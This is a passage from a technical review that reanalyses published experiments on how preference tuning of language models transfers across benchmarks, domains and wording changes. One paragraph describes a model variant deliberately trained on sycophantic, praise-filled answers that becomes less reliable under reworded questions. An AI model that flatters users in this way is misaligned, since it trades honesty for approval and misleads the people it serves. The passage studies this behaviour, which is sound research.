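| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | +57.14 | +8.16 | +61.22 | +6.12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench 2 | +55.10 | −8.16 | +51.02 | −6.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench 2 | +77.21 | +14.11 | +71.21 | +18.76 |
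| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 | +56.01 | +14.31 | +62.27 | +19.87 |

On MMLU-Pro, IPO raised in-domain accuracy by 47.48% for the smallest model, 43.75% for the middle one and 59.18% for the largest. Its transfer gains for the two smaller models were 15.56% and 14.58%, both larger than DPO's. On RewardBench 2, IPO raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 69.72% in-domain and 20.42% in transfer. It raised Qwen3-0.6B's in-domain accuracy by 53.06% but lowered its transfer accuracy by 8.23%.

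In all these comparisons, the in-domain gain was at least three times the transfer gain. Model size had no clear effect. The 1-billion-parameter model had the smallest in-domain gains on MMLU-Pro and the largest on RewardBench 2. The models also come from two families, so size isn't the only difference between them.

### Converting the changes into accuracies

These figures must be relative changes rather than accuracies or percentage points. Each is the accuracy after tuning minus the accuracy before, divided by the accuracy before. In the slides for their talk at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Gopalan and colleagues label such scores "Percentage accuracy improvement over base policy", which could mean either points or a relative change. Points are implausible because a model can gain 77.21 points only if it starts below 23%, and guessing between two answers yields 50%.

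The table omits the starting accuracies, but readers can infer them from the reported changes. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, DPO's changes of 57.14% and 8.16% are 28/49 and 4/49 to two decimal places. The entries for IPO and DPOP are 29/49, 30/49 and 3/49. This pattern would arise if the model had started at 49% and the team had calculated the changes from accuracies in whole percentage points.

On that reading, DPO on MMLU-Pro pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's pairwise accuracy from 49% to 77%, while DPO on UltraFeedback raised it to 53%. Most of the MMLU-Pro entries for Llama-3.2-1B fit a starting accuracy of 48%, which gives 67% in-domain and 51% in transfer. The Qwen3-0.6B entries are less consistent, but two fit a starting accuracy of 45%, which would give about 69% in-domain and 50% in transfer.

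Chance is 50%, so all three models appear to have started at or slightly below it. For the two smaller models, tuning on UltraFeedback did little more than raise pairwise accuracy to chance. A relative gain of 11.34% is therefore not evidence of useful transfer, because a model that chooses correctly between two answers half the time has not demonstrated any knowledge of the subject.

The two decimal places also suggest more precision than the data have. If the team rounded the accuracies before dividing, a rise from 49% to 53% could be anything from three to five points.

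### Qwen3-0.6B on RewardBench 2

In the table, only Qwen3-0.6B's results on RewardBench 2 got worse. DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the model's pairwise accuracy by 8.16%, which is again 4/49 and suggests a relative drop, from 49% to 45%.

The strength of the evidence for a four-point fall depends on the number of test prompts, and the description of the transfer test could fit either the 20% hold-out (about 374 prompts) or all 1,870 prompts. On the hold-out, the unpaired standard error of the change is 3.7 points, so the fall would be about one standard error. On all 1,870 prompts, it would be about two and a half. IPO and DPOP produced similar falls, which makes it less likely that an unlucky training run caused the result, but all three algorithms used the same training data and test prompts, so their results are not independent.

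UltraFeedback tuning raised the same model's MMLU-Pro score. This is slightly odd, because RewardBench 2 resembles UltraFeedback more than exam questions do, and both Llama models gained more on RewardBench 2 after DPO. A small model can evidently improve on one transfer test and get worse on another, so its score on one test doesn't reliably predict its scores on the others.

### Answers that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote itself

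For Llama-3.1-8B, the team also measured the accuracy of the model's written answers on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.37% before tuning and 27.06% after DPO on UltraFeedback. After in-domain tuning, it was 46.60% with DPO, 47.17% with IPO and 48.25% with DPOP. The table shows the accuracy for ten of the 14 subjects, in per cent.

| Subject | Before tuning | DPO, in-domain | DPO on UltraFeedback | IPO on UltraFeedback | DPOP on UltraFeedback |
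|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 25.37 | 46.60 | 27.06 | 31.73 | 32.64 |
| Biology | 55.93 | 76.50 | 52.44 | 60.67 | 60.39 |
| Business | 13.18 | 35.67 | 20.03 | 24.21 | 24.08 |
| Chemistry | 10.42 | 37.12 | 16.25 | 21.64 | 21.73 |
| Computer science | 24.39 | 42.78 | 26.59 | 31.46 | 31.22 |
| Economics | 38.98 | 59.24 | 37.80 | 44.55 | 43.60 |
| Engineering | 10.22 | 46.06 | 17.75 | 26.01 | 28.48 |
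| Health | 41.81 | 62.41 | 41.32 | 44.99 | 44.13 |
| History | 38.06 | 54.96 | 32.55 | 38.32 | 40.42 |
| Law | 27.25 | 42.20 | 23.61 | 27.88 | 30.43 |
| Mathematics | 11.77 | 28.97 | 16.51 | 17.99 | 20.28 |

DPO on UltraFeedback raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points, about three standard errors, but lowered it in five of these ten MMLU-Pro subjects. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in history (21 fewer correct answers out of 381), 3.6 in law (40 out of 1,101) and 3.5 in biology (25 out of 717), and by about a point or less in economics and health. The falls in history, law and biology are each between 1.3 and 2 unpaired standard errors. Across all five subjects, correct answers fell from 1,517 to 1,417 out of 3,861. That is 2.3 standard errors, which overstates the evidence because these subjects were grouped after seeing which ones fell.

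The losses came in subjects where the untuned model scored well above the 10% expected from guessing. Scores rose by five to eight points in business, chemistry, engineering and mathematics, where the model started between 10% and 13%. These subjects involve a lot of calculation, and because the starting scores were so close to chance, the gains may have little to do with knowledge. Perhaps the model learned from UltraFeedback to finish its answers in a usable form, which would help most where it had been failing to do so. In biology and history, where it already answered many questions correctly, the same training may have done some damage.

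Neither IPO nor DPOP lowered accuracy in any of the ten subjects, so training this model on UltraFeedback does not necessarily cause losses. The losses depended on the algorithm, or possibly on how strong the team's settings for it were.

Which algorithm transfers better depends on how accuracy is measured. DPO had a larger transfer gain than DPOP in pairwise accuracy (8.16% against 6.12%), but DPOP's generated-answer accuracy was more than five points higher.

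The starting scores are also hard to reconcile. If Llama-3.1-8B ranked the correct option first on 25% of the questions and had a pairwise accuracy of 49%, then on the remaining questions the correct option would have to beat fewer than a third of the wrong ones. That is possible but strange for a model with some knowledge of the subjects, and it is more likely that the two scores measure different things. For example, comparing whole answers in pairs can favour short ones, because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability.

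### What the in-domain gain might consist of

A rise of 21 points is far too large to be noise, but it's not clear what the model learned. Engineering accuracy went from 10% to 46% after one pass through pairs that contain answers but no worked solutions. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have learned that much engineering from them. It may have become used to ten-option questions and the expected answer format, and so learned to use knowledge it already had.

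The model may also have learned what the test's wrong options tend to look like. MMLU-Pro expanded questions from four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong options. A model that learned to recognise all six machine-written options on a question, and knew nothing else, could reach 25% by guessing among the other four. This is speculation, since the experiment doesn't separate such a shortcut from better use of knowledge. Replacing the wrong options with newly written ones would help test it.

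Another missing comparison is SFT on the same questions. The model might have gained just as much from training on the correct answers alone, in which case the rejected answers contributed little.

Separate models took the in-domain and transfer tests, so the results show weak transfer but can't show whether there is a trade-off. The team could have checked for one without further training by running the MMLU-Pro models on RewardBench 2 and the RewardBench 2 models on MMLU-Pro, which would have given each tuned model both an in-domain and a transfer score.

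### Training only some of the weights

In an appendix, Gopalan and colleagues varied how much of each model they trained. These models are stacks of similar layers called transformer blocks, and the team trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the blocks. For the two smaller models, the in-domain tests also included training only the last block and training a rank-4 LoRA adapter in that block. They kept the other settings the same within each comparison and averaged over 20 random seeds.

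Accuracy tended to rise with the share of weights trained, though the gains shrank beyond 75%. The team describes this as a general trend across models and datasets, for the in-domain and transfer tests together. It doesn't support the theory that a model with more trainable weights does worse on transfer tests because it can fit its training pairs more closely and forget more of everything else. However, the trend covers transfer from UltraFeedback, so training more weights on MMLU-Pro pairs might still harm other abilities.

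The LoRA result doesn't apply to LoRA as developers normally use it. In Llama-3.2-1B, a rank-4 adapter on the attention matrices of a single block trains about 53,000 parameters, out of 1.2 billion in the model. Developers usually put adapters in every block and often give them a higher rank.

### A medical model with 0.1 billion parameters

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested one tuned model on both the kind of question it was tuned on and another kind. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch, first on general text and then on medical text. They then applied SFT on MedMCQA, a collection of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams that includes about 183,000 training questions. For DPO, they paired each question's correct answer with each of its wrong answers and used a beta of 0.1.

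The in-domain test was MedMCQA's validation set of 4,183 questions. The transfer test was 1,862 MMLU questions in nine medical subjects. The shift between training and transfer is mild, because the transfer questions have the same format and cover the same broad field as the training questions.

DPO raised accuracy from 33.9% to 34.9% on MedMCQA, the in-domain benchmark, and from 29.7% to 32.4% on MMLU, the transfer benchmark. One passage in the paper calls the MMLU change a slight regression, but both results tables show a rise, and a later passage gives the gain as 2.7 points. In an unpaired comparison, the MedMCQA gain is about one standard error and the MMLU gain about 1.8. The team ran paired tests only to compare the final model with other developers' models. Paired tests of the SFT and DPO versions would have shown whether either gain was more than noise.

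Taken at face value, these scores belong in the "gain, gain" row of the first section's table. A more cautious reading is that they show no sign of a trade-off, but the model had little accuracy to lose because it started near the 25% that guessing gives on both tests.

DPO changed the model's probabilities much more than its accuracy. The average gap between the log-probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong one grew from 0.104 to 0.540, a factor of 5.2. The correct answer went from typically 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one to 1.7 times. Accuracy barely moved because it depends only on which option the model finds most likely. Multiplying every gap by 5.2, including the gaps on questions the model got wrong, would have raised the average by the same factor without changing any answer. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make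 and did not add missing knowledge.

Two features of the training probably limited the change in accuracy. SFT had already trained the model on the correct answers to the same questions, whereas Gopalan and colleagues report no such stage before their 21-point gain. The DPO run also had only a small effect, lowering the validation loss from DPO's starting value of 0.693 to 0.661. A longer run or a higher learning rate could affect the transfer score quite differently.

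The team tuned separate models for two other medical benchmarks and tested them only in-domain. DPO added 1.5 points on MedQA, which uses longer questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 0.3 points on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract before answering. Both changes are within one standard error.

### Statistics questions against mathematics and science

In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) adapted the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to statistics and reported scores after each stage of training. Their main test was 287 multiple-choice questions in the style of AP Statistics, an introductory college-level course taught in American high schools. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20%. They also tested every version on GSM8K and ARC.

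The experiments used three training routes. Two started from the pretrained model and trained it further on statistics texts before SFT. The second of these added general instruction tuning between those two stages. The third route started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The DPO data combined about 2,400 statistics pairs, generated with Google's Gemini, with a similar number of mathematics pairs. The GRPO data combined 2,255 statistics examples with 1,000 or 4,000 training problems from GSM8K.

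The table shows percentage scores immediately before and after preference tuning. The version numbers refer to different SFT data mixtures and settings, and the ranks refer to the size of the LoRA adapter.

| Starting point | Algorithm | AP Statistics | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then SFT | DPO | 26.13 → 26.48 | 33.89 → 27.90 | 43.52 → 43.34 |
| Pretrained, then instruction tuning and SFT | DPO | 25.78 → 26.13 | 36.47 → 26.99 | 43.52 → 43.17 |
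| Instruct, SFT v1 | GRPO, rank 8 | 37.98 → 38.33 | 57.92 → 58.45 | 41.89 → 42.32 |
| Instruct, SFT v2 | GRPO, rank 32 | 39.72 → 40.07 | 58.53 → 55.42 | 40.36 → 39.85 |
| Instruct, SFT v2 | GRPO, rank 8 | 39.72 → 40.42 | 58.53 → 53.98 | 40.36 → 39.85 |
| Instruct, SFT v2 | GRPO, rank 16 | 39.72 → 40.07 | 58.53 → 57.16 | 40.36 → 35.32 |
| Instruct, SFT v2 | DPO | 39.72 → 40.07 | 58.53 → 57.85 | 40.36 → 40.27 |
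| Instruct, SFT v3.3 | DPO | 41.46 → 41.46 | 53.60 → 57.24 | 36.77 → 41.13 |
| Instruct, SFT v3.4 | DPO | 41.11 → 41.46 | 54.59 → 58.98 | 40.61 → 41.81 |

These nine rows give no good evidence that preference tuning improved the statistics score. Six of them look like trade-offs, with a gain on statistics and losses on both other tests, but the statistics score never changed by more than two questions out of 287. Each question is worth 0.35 points, and the standard error of such a change is about four points without pairing.

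Some of the losses are much better established. GSM8K scores fell by 6.0 and 9.5 points on the two routes that began with the pretrained model, more than three and five standard errors respectively. Zeng and Huang suggest that the model without instruction tuning followed instructions too poorly to learn from the difference between preferred and rejected answers. They think the model with instruction tuning followed instructions better but still lacked well-integrated knowledge, which made preference tuning unstable. On the Instruct route, GRPO lowered the GSM8K score by 4.6 points with rank 8 and the ARC score by 5.0 points with rank 16, each a little over two standard errors. The paper describes ARC as the easy set of 2,357 questions, but the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,172, the size of the harder ARC-Challenge test, so the standard errors here assume 1,172 questions.

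These tests don't divide clearly into in-domain and transfer tests. The AP questions came from a practice-test website, whereas Gemini generated the statistics pairs, so the statistics score measures performance on the target subject rather than on held-out questions from the training source. GSM8K is not purely a transfer test either, because its training problems were part of the GRPO data and of the SFT data for v2, v3.3 and v3.4, and the DPO data contained mathematics pairs. GRPO's losses on GSM8K are more surprising because its training included that kind of problem. Only ARC was clearly outside the training data.

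Zeng and Huang conclude that DPO is more stable than GRPO and can restore general abilities that SFT had weakened. The v3.3 and v3.4 results fit this conclusion, since GSM8K scores rose by about four points in both and ARC scores rose by about the same amount in v3.3. However, each result comes from a single training run, and the mathematics pairs could explain the recovery on GSM8K. DPO also greatly lowered GSM8K scores on the other two routes, so its stability depended on the starting model.

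For the best of these models, SFT v3.4 followed by DPO, the result depends on the baseline. DPO raised all three scores relative to the SFT model. The original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 37.63% on AP Statistics, 64.44% on GSM8K and 43.60% on ARC. Compared with that model, the tuned model answered 11 more statistics questions correctly but scored 5.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1.8 points lower on ARC. SFT caused these losses, and DPO recovered part of them.

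## Experiments with a changed domain or misleading cues

The medical and statistics models were mostly tested on multiple-choice questions much like those they had trained on. Other experiments change the subject, style or wording of the test, or plant misleading patterns in the training data. Some use open-ended tasks, such as writing summaries. A judging model usually scores these, so the result measures preference. Others use questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and measure accuracy. A ten-point change in a preference score is not equivalent to a ten-point change in accuracy.

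### From Reddit posts to news, and from engineering to cooking

Karouzos and colleagues tuned two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on preferences from a source domain, then tested them in both that domain and a target domain. They compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO with SFT alone, all with rank-16 LoRA adapters. Besides the summarisation and advice tasks described in the first section, they ran a safety experiment with source prompts about cybercrime and target prompts about violence and physical harm.

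For summaries and advice, GPT-5-nano compared each answer with a human-written one. The table shows the percentage of summarisation comparisons in which it preferred the answer from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts (source) | News articles (target) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 |
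| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO, KTO and ORPO, which learn from a fixed set of answers, over-specialise in the source domain. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which score the model's own new answers. They report that DPO's gap is about ten times GRPO's.

The gap between Reddit and news scores makes DPO look worse than it was. The DPO and GRPO models scored within a point of each other on news articles, and DPO's gap is larger only because its model scored 27 points higher than GRPO's on Reddit posts. Compared with the SFT model, DPO added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, so there was no trade-off between the two. KTO also improved both scores, while ORPO's were within two points of the SFT model's.

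Only PPO scored clearly below the SFT model, by 15 points on Reddit, its own training domain. On news, it scored 24 points above the SFT model. The team attributes the lower Reddit score partly to PPO's unstable training, which made the model forget features of the Reddit task.

They say the offline and online methods differed because an offline method keeps reinforcing whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones in the source data, including features peculiar to Reddit. An online method trains on answers that change as the model changes. This is plausible, but DPO also had a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times that of PPO and GRPO. Learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation, because KTO had a gap of 30 points with a rate of only 8 × 10⁻⁷.

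Changing the SFT stage moved the news score by about 30 points, but the score on Reddit, the training domain, by no more than five. When the team applied DPO directly to the pretrained Llama model, it scored 85% on Reddit and 38% on news. With SFT on Reddit data first, it scored 90% and 58%. With SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, it scored 88% and 69%, although the preference pairs still came only from Reddit.

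After SFT on news and DPO on Reddit preferences, OLMo-3-7B scored 91.0% on Reddit and 60.4% on news, a gap of 30.6 points. But DPO again raised both scores substantially, from 39.6% on Reddit and 38.2% on news with SFT alone.

### Advice and safety

Tuning on engineering data had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B's performance on cooking questions. The model won 61.4% of comparisons before any tuning, 60.1% after SFT on engineering answers and 61.5% after DPO on engineering preferences.

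The judge may have missed some of the damage. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model answered that they stop the bird from sticking and soak up fat that could smoke or catch fire. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as an engineer's way of answering a cook. They then used a second judging prompt that penalised technical language out of place on a cooking forum. With this prompt, the win rate was 57.1% for the SFT model and 57.6% for the DPO model. Both rates were three or four points lower than with the ordinary prompt, but the DPO model still did no worse than the SFT model.

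The team also compared the ordinary judge with three human annotators per forum, using 60 pairs of answers from each forum. Leaving out ties, the judge agreed with individual annotators on 62% to 80% of pairs. The annotators agreed with one another on 69% of engineering pairs and 77% of cooking pairs. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another person, but a difference of one or two points on this task means very little because people often disagreed about which advice was more helpful.

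The safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. Applying KTO directly to the pretrained OLMo model raised the score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime prompts and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence prompts. Applying DPO to the same model instead raised the scores to 55.2% and 58.1%. For Llama, GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime data raised the scores only from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence. The team concludes from the SFT results that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not transfer to violence, but the KTO result on OLMo suggests that it can.

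### Pseudo-labelling the new domain

The best scores in the target domains came from pseudo-labelling, which produces preference pairs without asking people to judge answers. A larger "teacher" model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three answers to each prompt from the target domain. Karouzos and colleagues treated each as the preferred answer and the existing human answer as the rejected one, and used this data for both SFT and preference tuning. Because the training now used news articles, the news test became an in-domain test.

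The team also had the teacher write summaries of Reddit posts to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the domain. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with Reddit first and news second.

| Training data | SFT alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human data from Reddit | 59.6 and 36.1 | 89.9 and 58.1 |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 72.4 and 44.2 | 90.5 and 62.9 |
| Teacher's summaries of news | 95.7 and 83.4 | 95.8 and 78.5 |

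With DPO, training on the teacher's Reddit summaries raised the news score by five points over human data, and training on its news summaries raised it by another 16. The team concludes that most of the benefit came from using data from the right domain.

The Reddit scores make this conclusion less secure. After SFT on the teacher's news summaries, the model won 95.7% of comparisons on Reddit posts, compared with 72.4% after SFT on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts. If matching the training domain to the test domain were the main benefit, training on the Reddit summaries should have worked better. The larger quantity of news data doesn't explain the difference, because SFT on a tenth of it still gave a 92.8% win rate. One possibility, which the experiment didn't test, is that the teacher wrote fuller summaries of news articles because they are longer than Reddit posts, and that the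 judge preferred fuller summaries.

The best news score, 83.4%, also came without preference tuning, from SFT on the teacher's news summaries. Adding DPO lowered this by five points, while KTO, ORPO and GRPO reached 83.0%, 82.4% and 80.2%. The improvement came from imitating a larger model's answers. In a sample of 200 pairs, the judge preferred the teacher's news summary to the human one 96.5% of the time, so a model that copied the teacher was likely to win most of its comparisons.

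In the safety experiment, DPO after pseudo-labelling sharply lowered scores on both tests, so there was no trade-off between them. SFT on the teacher's answers had brought OLMo to 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence, but DPO on pairs from the same teacher cut these scores to 74.5% and 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept both above 95%. An algorithm can therefore undo gains from SFT even when its preference pairs favour the same behaviour.

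### What pseudo-labelling cost in diversity

To measure diversity, the team had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. One measure, semantic diversity, is one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same article, so it is close to zero when the summaries all mean nearly the same thing. It was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.41 after KTO, 0.35 after GRPO, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. With pseudo-labelled news data, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for SFT and the offline methods, but was higher for PPO (0.22) and GRPO (0.25).

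The summaries of different articles also became more alike. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began "The article discusses" and then reported what the author described, cited or advised. The team found this template in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries, close to the teacher's rate, and in about 0.2% of human summaries.

A model with low diversity can still be accurate. Low diversity matters little to someone who wants one reliable summary, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants several ideas for a story. Most of the fall in diversity came from SFT on the teacher's summaries, which had already lowered it to 0.07 before preference tuning.

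### Unfamiliar instructions and harmful requests

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., EACL Student Research Workshop, 2026) compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on the first-generation LLaMA-7B. All four started from the same SFT model, trained on AlpacaFarm's instruction data. The preference data combined AlpacaFarm instructions with safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful requests and rated answers.

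The in-domain test used 1,033 AlpacaFarm instructions. To test transfer, the team used the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, 533 harder, multi-step instructions, and 1,311 Reddit posts to summarise. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each answer to an instruction was at least as factual as a reference answer. A separate classifier checked whether the Reddit posts supported the summaries. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed when sampled at a low temperature (0.1).

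| Model | In-domain instructions | AlpacaEval | Harder instructions | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.1 | 62.0 | 75.8 | 83.0 |
| DPO | 77.9 | 63.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| KTO | 78.3 | 65.8 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| ORPO | 80.3 | 64.2 | 77.1 | 82.9 |
| PPO | 76.2 | 58.9 | 74.5 | 83.2 |

DPO and KTO gained about two points in-domain and seven or eight on the harder instructions, where the gains are about three unpaired standard errors. ORPO gained the most in-domain, 4.2 points, but only 1.3 on the harder instructions. The summarisation scores barely changed.

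PPO comes closest to showing a trade-off. At a temperature of 1.0, where sampling is more random, it gained 3.6 points in-domain and lost 1.6 on AlpacaEval, though the loss is less than one standard error. PPO's scores at the lower temperature are also uncertain, because a second table in the paper implies 65.7% on AlpacaEval and 84.2% on the harder instructions, which would turn both losses shown above into gains.

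Part of the gain in factuality from DPO and KTO could come from longer answers. The judge scored factuality, which Janiak and colleagues define for instructions as accuracy and completeness, so a longer answer can score better by covering more. In-domain, 66% of the SFT model's answers were at least as concise as the reference, compared with 49% for DPO and 43% for KTO.

Three expert annotators checked the judge on 1,920 pairs of answers. They agreed with it on 77.6% of factuality judgements, 63.2% of conciseness judgements and 98.4% of safety judgements. However, the answers came from Llama-3.1-70B, Command R+, Mistral NeMo and Mixtral 8×7B, one of which was also the judge. These models are all larger or newer than LLaMA-7B. The check supports the judging method in general but doesn't establish how well the judge recognises the mistakes of the tuned LLaMA models.

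The safety results varied much more between algorithms. On held-out PKU-SafeRLHF requests, the SFT model gave a harmful answer 17.4% of the time, KTO 4.5% and DPO 1.9%. The gap between KTO and DPO was much wider on DataAdvisor, a set of harmful requests from another source, where the rates were 91.4% for SFT, 37.1% for KTO and 2.6% for DPO. The improvement over SFT was large partly because the SFT data contained no dedicated safety examples.

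When the team repeated the experiment with a Qwen2 model, the order reversed. At a temperature of 1.0, the model trained with KTO gave harmful answers to 15.8% of DataAdvisor requests, and the model trained with DPO to 42.1%. Which algorithm transferred better therefore depended on the starting model, or on how well each algorithm's settings suited that model.

### Misleading cues planted in the training data

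A model can also learn a shortcut that works on its training questions but not on others. For example, if most correct answers in the preference pairs contain a date and the wrong ones do not, the model may learn to prefer dates. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such cues in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and compared the resulting models on a wider range of questions.

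The study used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B and trained each separately with SFT, DPO and KTO. With nine kinds of cue, three models, three algorithms and two proportions, this produced 162 trained models. A program checked the answers to maths problems from GSM8K and whether responses followed instructions such as a word limit. GPT-4o mini judged whether answers to questions about a passage of text were correct.

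Some cues were words or dates that appeared only in correct answers. Others came from restricting the training data. In one maths set, all the correct answers were between 1 and 5, and in one set of questions about passages, every preferred answer was "no answer".

The table shows how many points accuracy changed when the share of affected examples rose from 10% to 90%. Each cell lists the changes for the 3B, 8B and 70B models, calculated from the published accuracies and rounded.

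| Task and cue | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 | +6, +12, +14 | 0, −1, −1 | −3, −6, −6 |
| Maths, certain words | +1, −2, +5 | +1, 0, +1 | +1, 0, +1 |
| Passages, certain words | −2, +2, +1 | +1, 0, 0 | +2, −5, +2 |
| Passages, dates | +1, +1, +6 | −2, 0, −1 | 0, +2, +1 |
| Passages, answers late in the text | −13, −12, −11 | 0, −1, 0 | −2, −1, −1 |
| Passages, "no answer" | −32, −35, −40 | 0, −6, −2 | −6, −23, −3 |
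| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | −6, −3, −8 | −2, −3, −4 | +3, −3, +5 |

With misleading cues, preference tuning hurt the 8B model most, rather than the smallest model. Averaged over the seven rows, DPO's change was −0.4 points for the 3B model, −1.5 for the 8B model and −1.0 for the 70B model. KTO's changes were −0.9, −5.0 and −0.1, and much of the 8B model's loss came from the "no answer" set. Only SFT showed the expected pattern of smaller losses in larger models, but its average losses were close together, at 6.3, 5.4 and 4.8 points.

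The table omits two instruction tests on which nearly all the models scored below 10%. The exception was the 3B model after DPO, which scored 34% on one of them with few affected examples and 32% with many. The 3B model usually had the lowest accuracy on the maths and passage tests, mostly because it was weaker to begin with.

Many of the smaller changes could be noise. The maths scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that the test had 500 questions. For a model scoring near 70%, the unpaired standard error of a change would then be 2.9 points, and every change in maths score after DPO is less than half of that.

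### Whether DPO resisted the cues or hardly learned

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths, while SFT does better on questions about passages. At the 10% level, DPO scored between 67% and 87% on maths, against 47% to 66% for SFT. On passages at the same level, SFT scored between 37% and 48%, against 27% to 35% for DPO.

DPO may have been stable only because the model learned little from its training data. The 3B model's accuracy on passages stayed between 25.5% and 27.8% in all eight DPO runs, whichever cue the team had planted and however often it appeared. If the model had learned much, its accuracy would probably have varied more, especially when 90% of the preferred answers were "no answer". DPO made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, while SFT made three passes at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and so had far more opportunity to learn both the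 task and the cue.

The results include no scores for the untuned models, which would have helped show whether in-domain gains cause losses elsewhere. Zeng and Huang measured 64.4% on GSM8K for the untuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although their test set-up may have differed. If that figure is roughly right here, DPO left the 3B model's maths accuracy roughly unchanged, at between 67% and 69%, and SFT lowered it to between 47% and 55%. A model that gained nothing in-domain is weak evidence on this question.

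It would also have helped to train a set of models with no planted cues, since even the 10% condition contains some, and to include test questions with the cue attached to a wrong answer. If a model had learned that answers with dates are correct, its accuracy should fall sharply on questions where only the wrong answer contains a date. Accuracy on ordinary test questions can show whether the training harmed the model, but not whether the model was using the cue.

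### Reworded questions and a model with 0.5 billion parameters

The most direct test of changed wording here is *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a Stanford course project by Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT on a collection of chat examples and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They tested the model before and after DPO with HELM, a benchmark suite that measures accuracy, robustness, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and other properties. To measure robustness, HELM makes small changes to a question, such as typing errors, and scores the model by its worst answer among the versions.

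In the project's headline result, the robustness score fell from 0.72 to 0.24 after DPO, the accuracy score from 0.78 to 0.56 and the calibration score from 0.64 to 0.16. Each score is a mean win rate, the fraction of the project's other models that a model beat, averaged over the tests. A model can lose most of its win rate with hardly any change in accuracy if it falls from just above the others to just below them.

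The next table shows the underlying scores in per cent. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, while NaturalQuestions and QuAC require written answers, which HELM scores by their overlap with a reference answer.

| Test | Original questions, SFT → DPO | Robustness score, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 65.0 → 60.0 | 45.0 → 30.0 |
| NaturalQuestions | 61.9 → 63.0 | 50.4 → 49.1 |
| QuAC | 33.2 → 29.1 | 16.4 → 12.7 |
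| MMLU | 47.8 → 47.6 | 47.8 → 47.6 |
| HellaSwag | 49.0 → 47.3 | 49.0 → 47.3 |

For MMLU and HellaSwag, the robustness scores are identical to the accuracies for every model in the project, so HELM apparently didn't alter those questions. Only the other three tests measure sensitivity to wording. On QuAC, the score fell by about four points with or without the changes, which suggests a general loss rather than greater sensitivity to wording. On NaturalQuestions, neither score changed much.

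BoolQ is the exception, because DPO lowered the score on the original questions by five points and the robustness score by 15. All the BoolQ scores are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of 100 questions. If so, the 15-point fall is a little over two unpaired standard errors. DPO also returned the robustness score to roughly its level before SFT, which was 31%.

Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira also trained three versions on preferred answers that Gemma 3 12B had rewritten in a particular style. The sycophantic version was trained on answers full of praise for the user. It scored 63% on the original BoolQ questions, almost the same as the SFT model, but its robustness score was only 16%, compared with 45% for SFT. The persuasive version scored 71% on the original questions and 49% on robustness, better than SFT on both. All three versions were trained for only 100 steps and with a much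 lower beta than ordinary DPO, so style was not the only difference from the UltraFeedback model. Still, the sycophantic version shows that a model can keep its accuracy on the original questions while becoming much less reliable when the wording changes.

Even the BoolQ results can't establish a trade-off, because the project didn't show that DPO improved in-domain performance. The DPO model ranked 67% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but there is no comparable figure for the SFT model. In a separate comparison on 50 prompts, a reward model scored the SFT and DPO models above the pretrained model 82% of the time each.

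### Changing the order of the options

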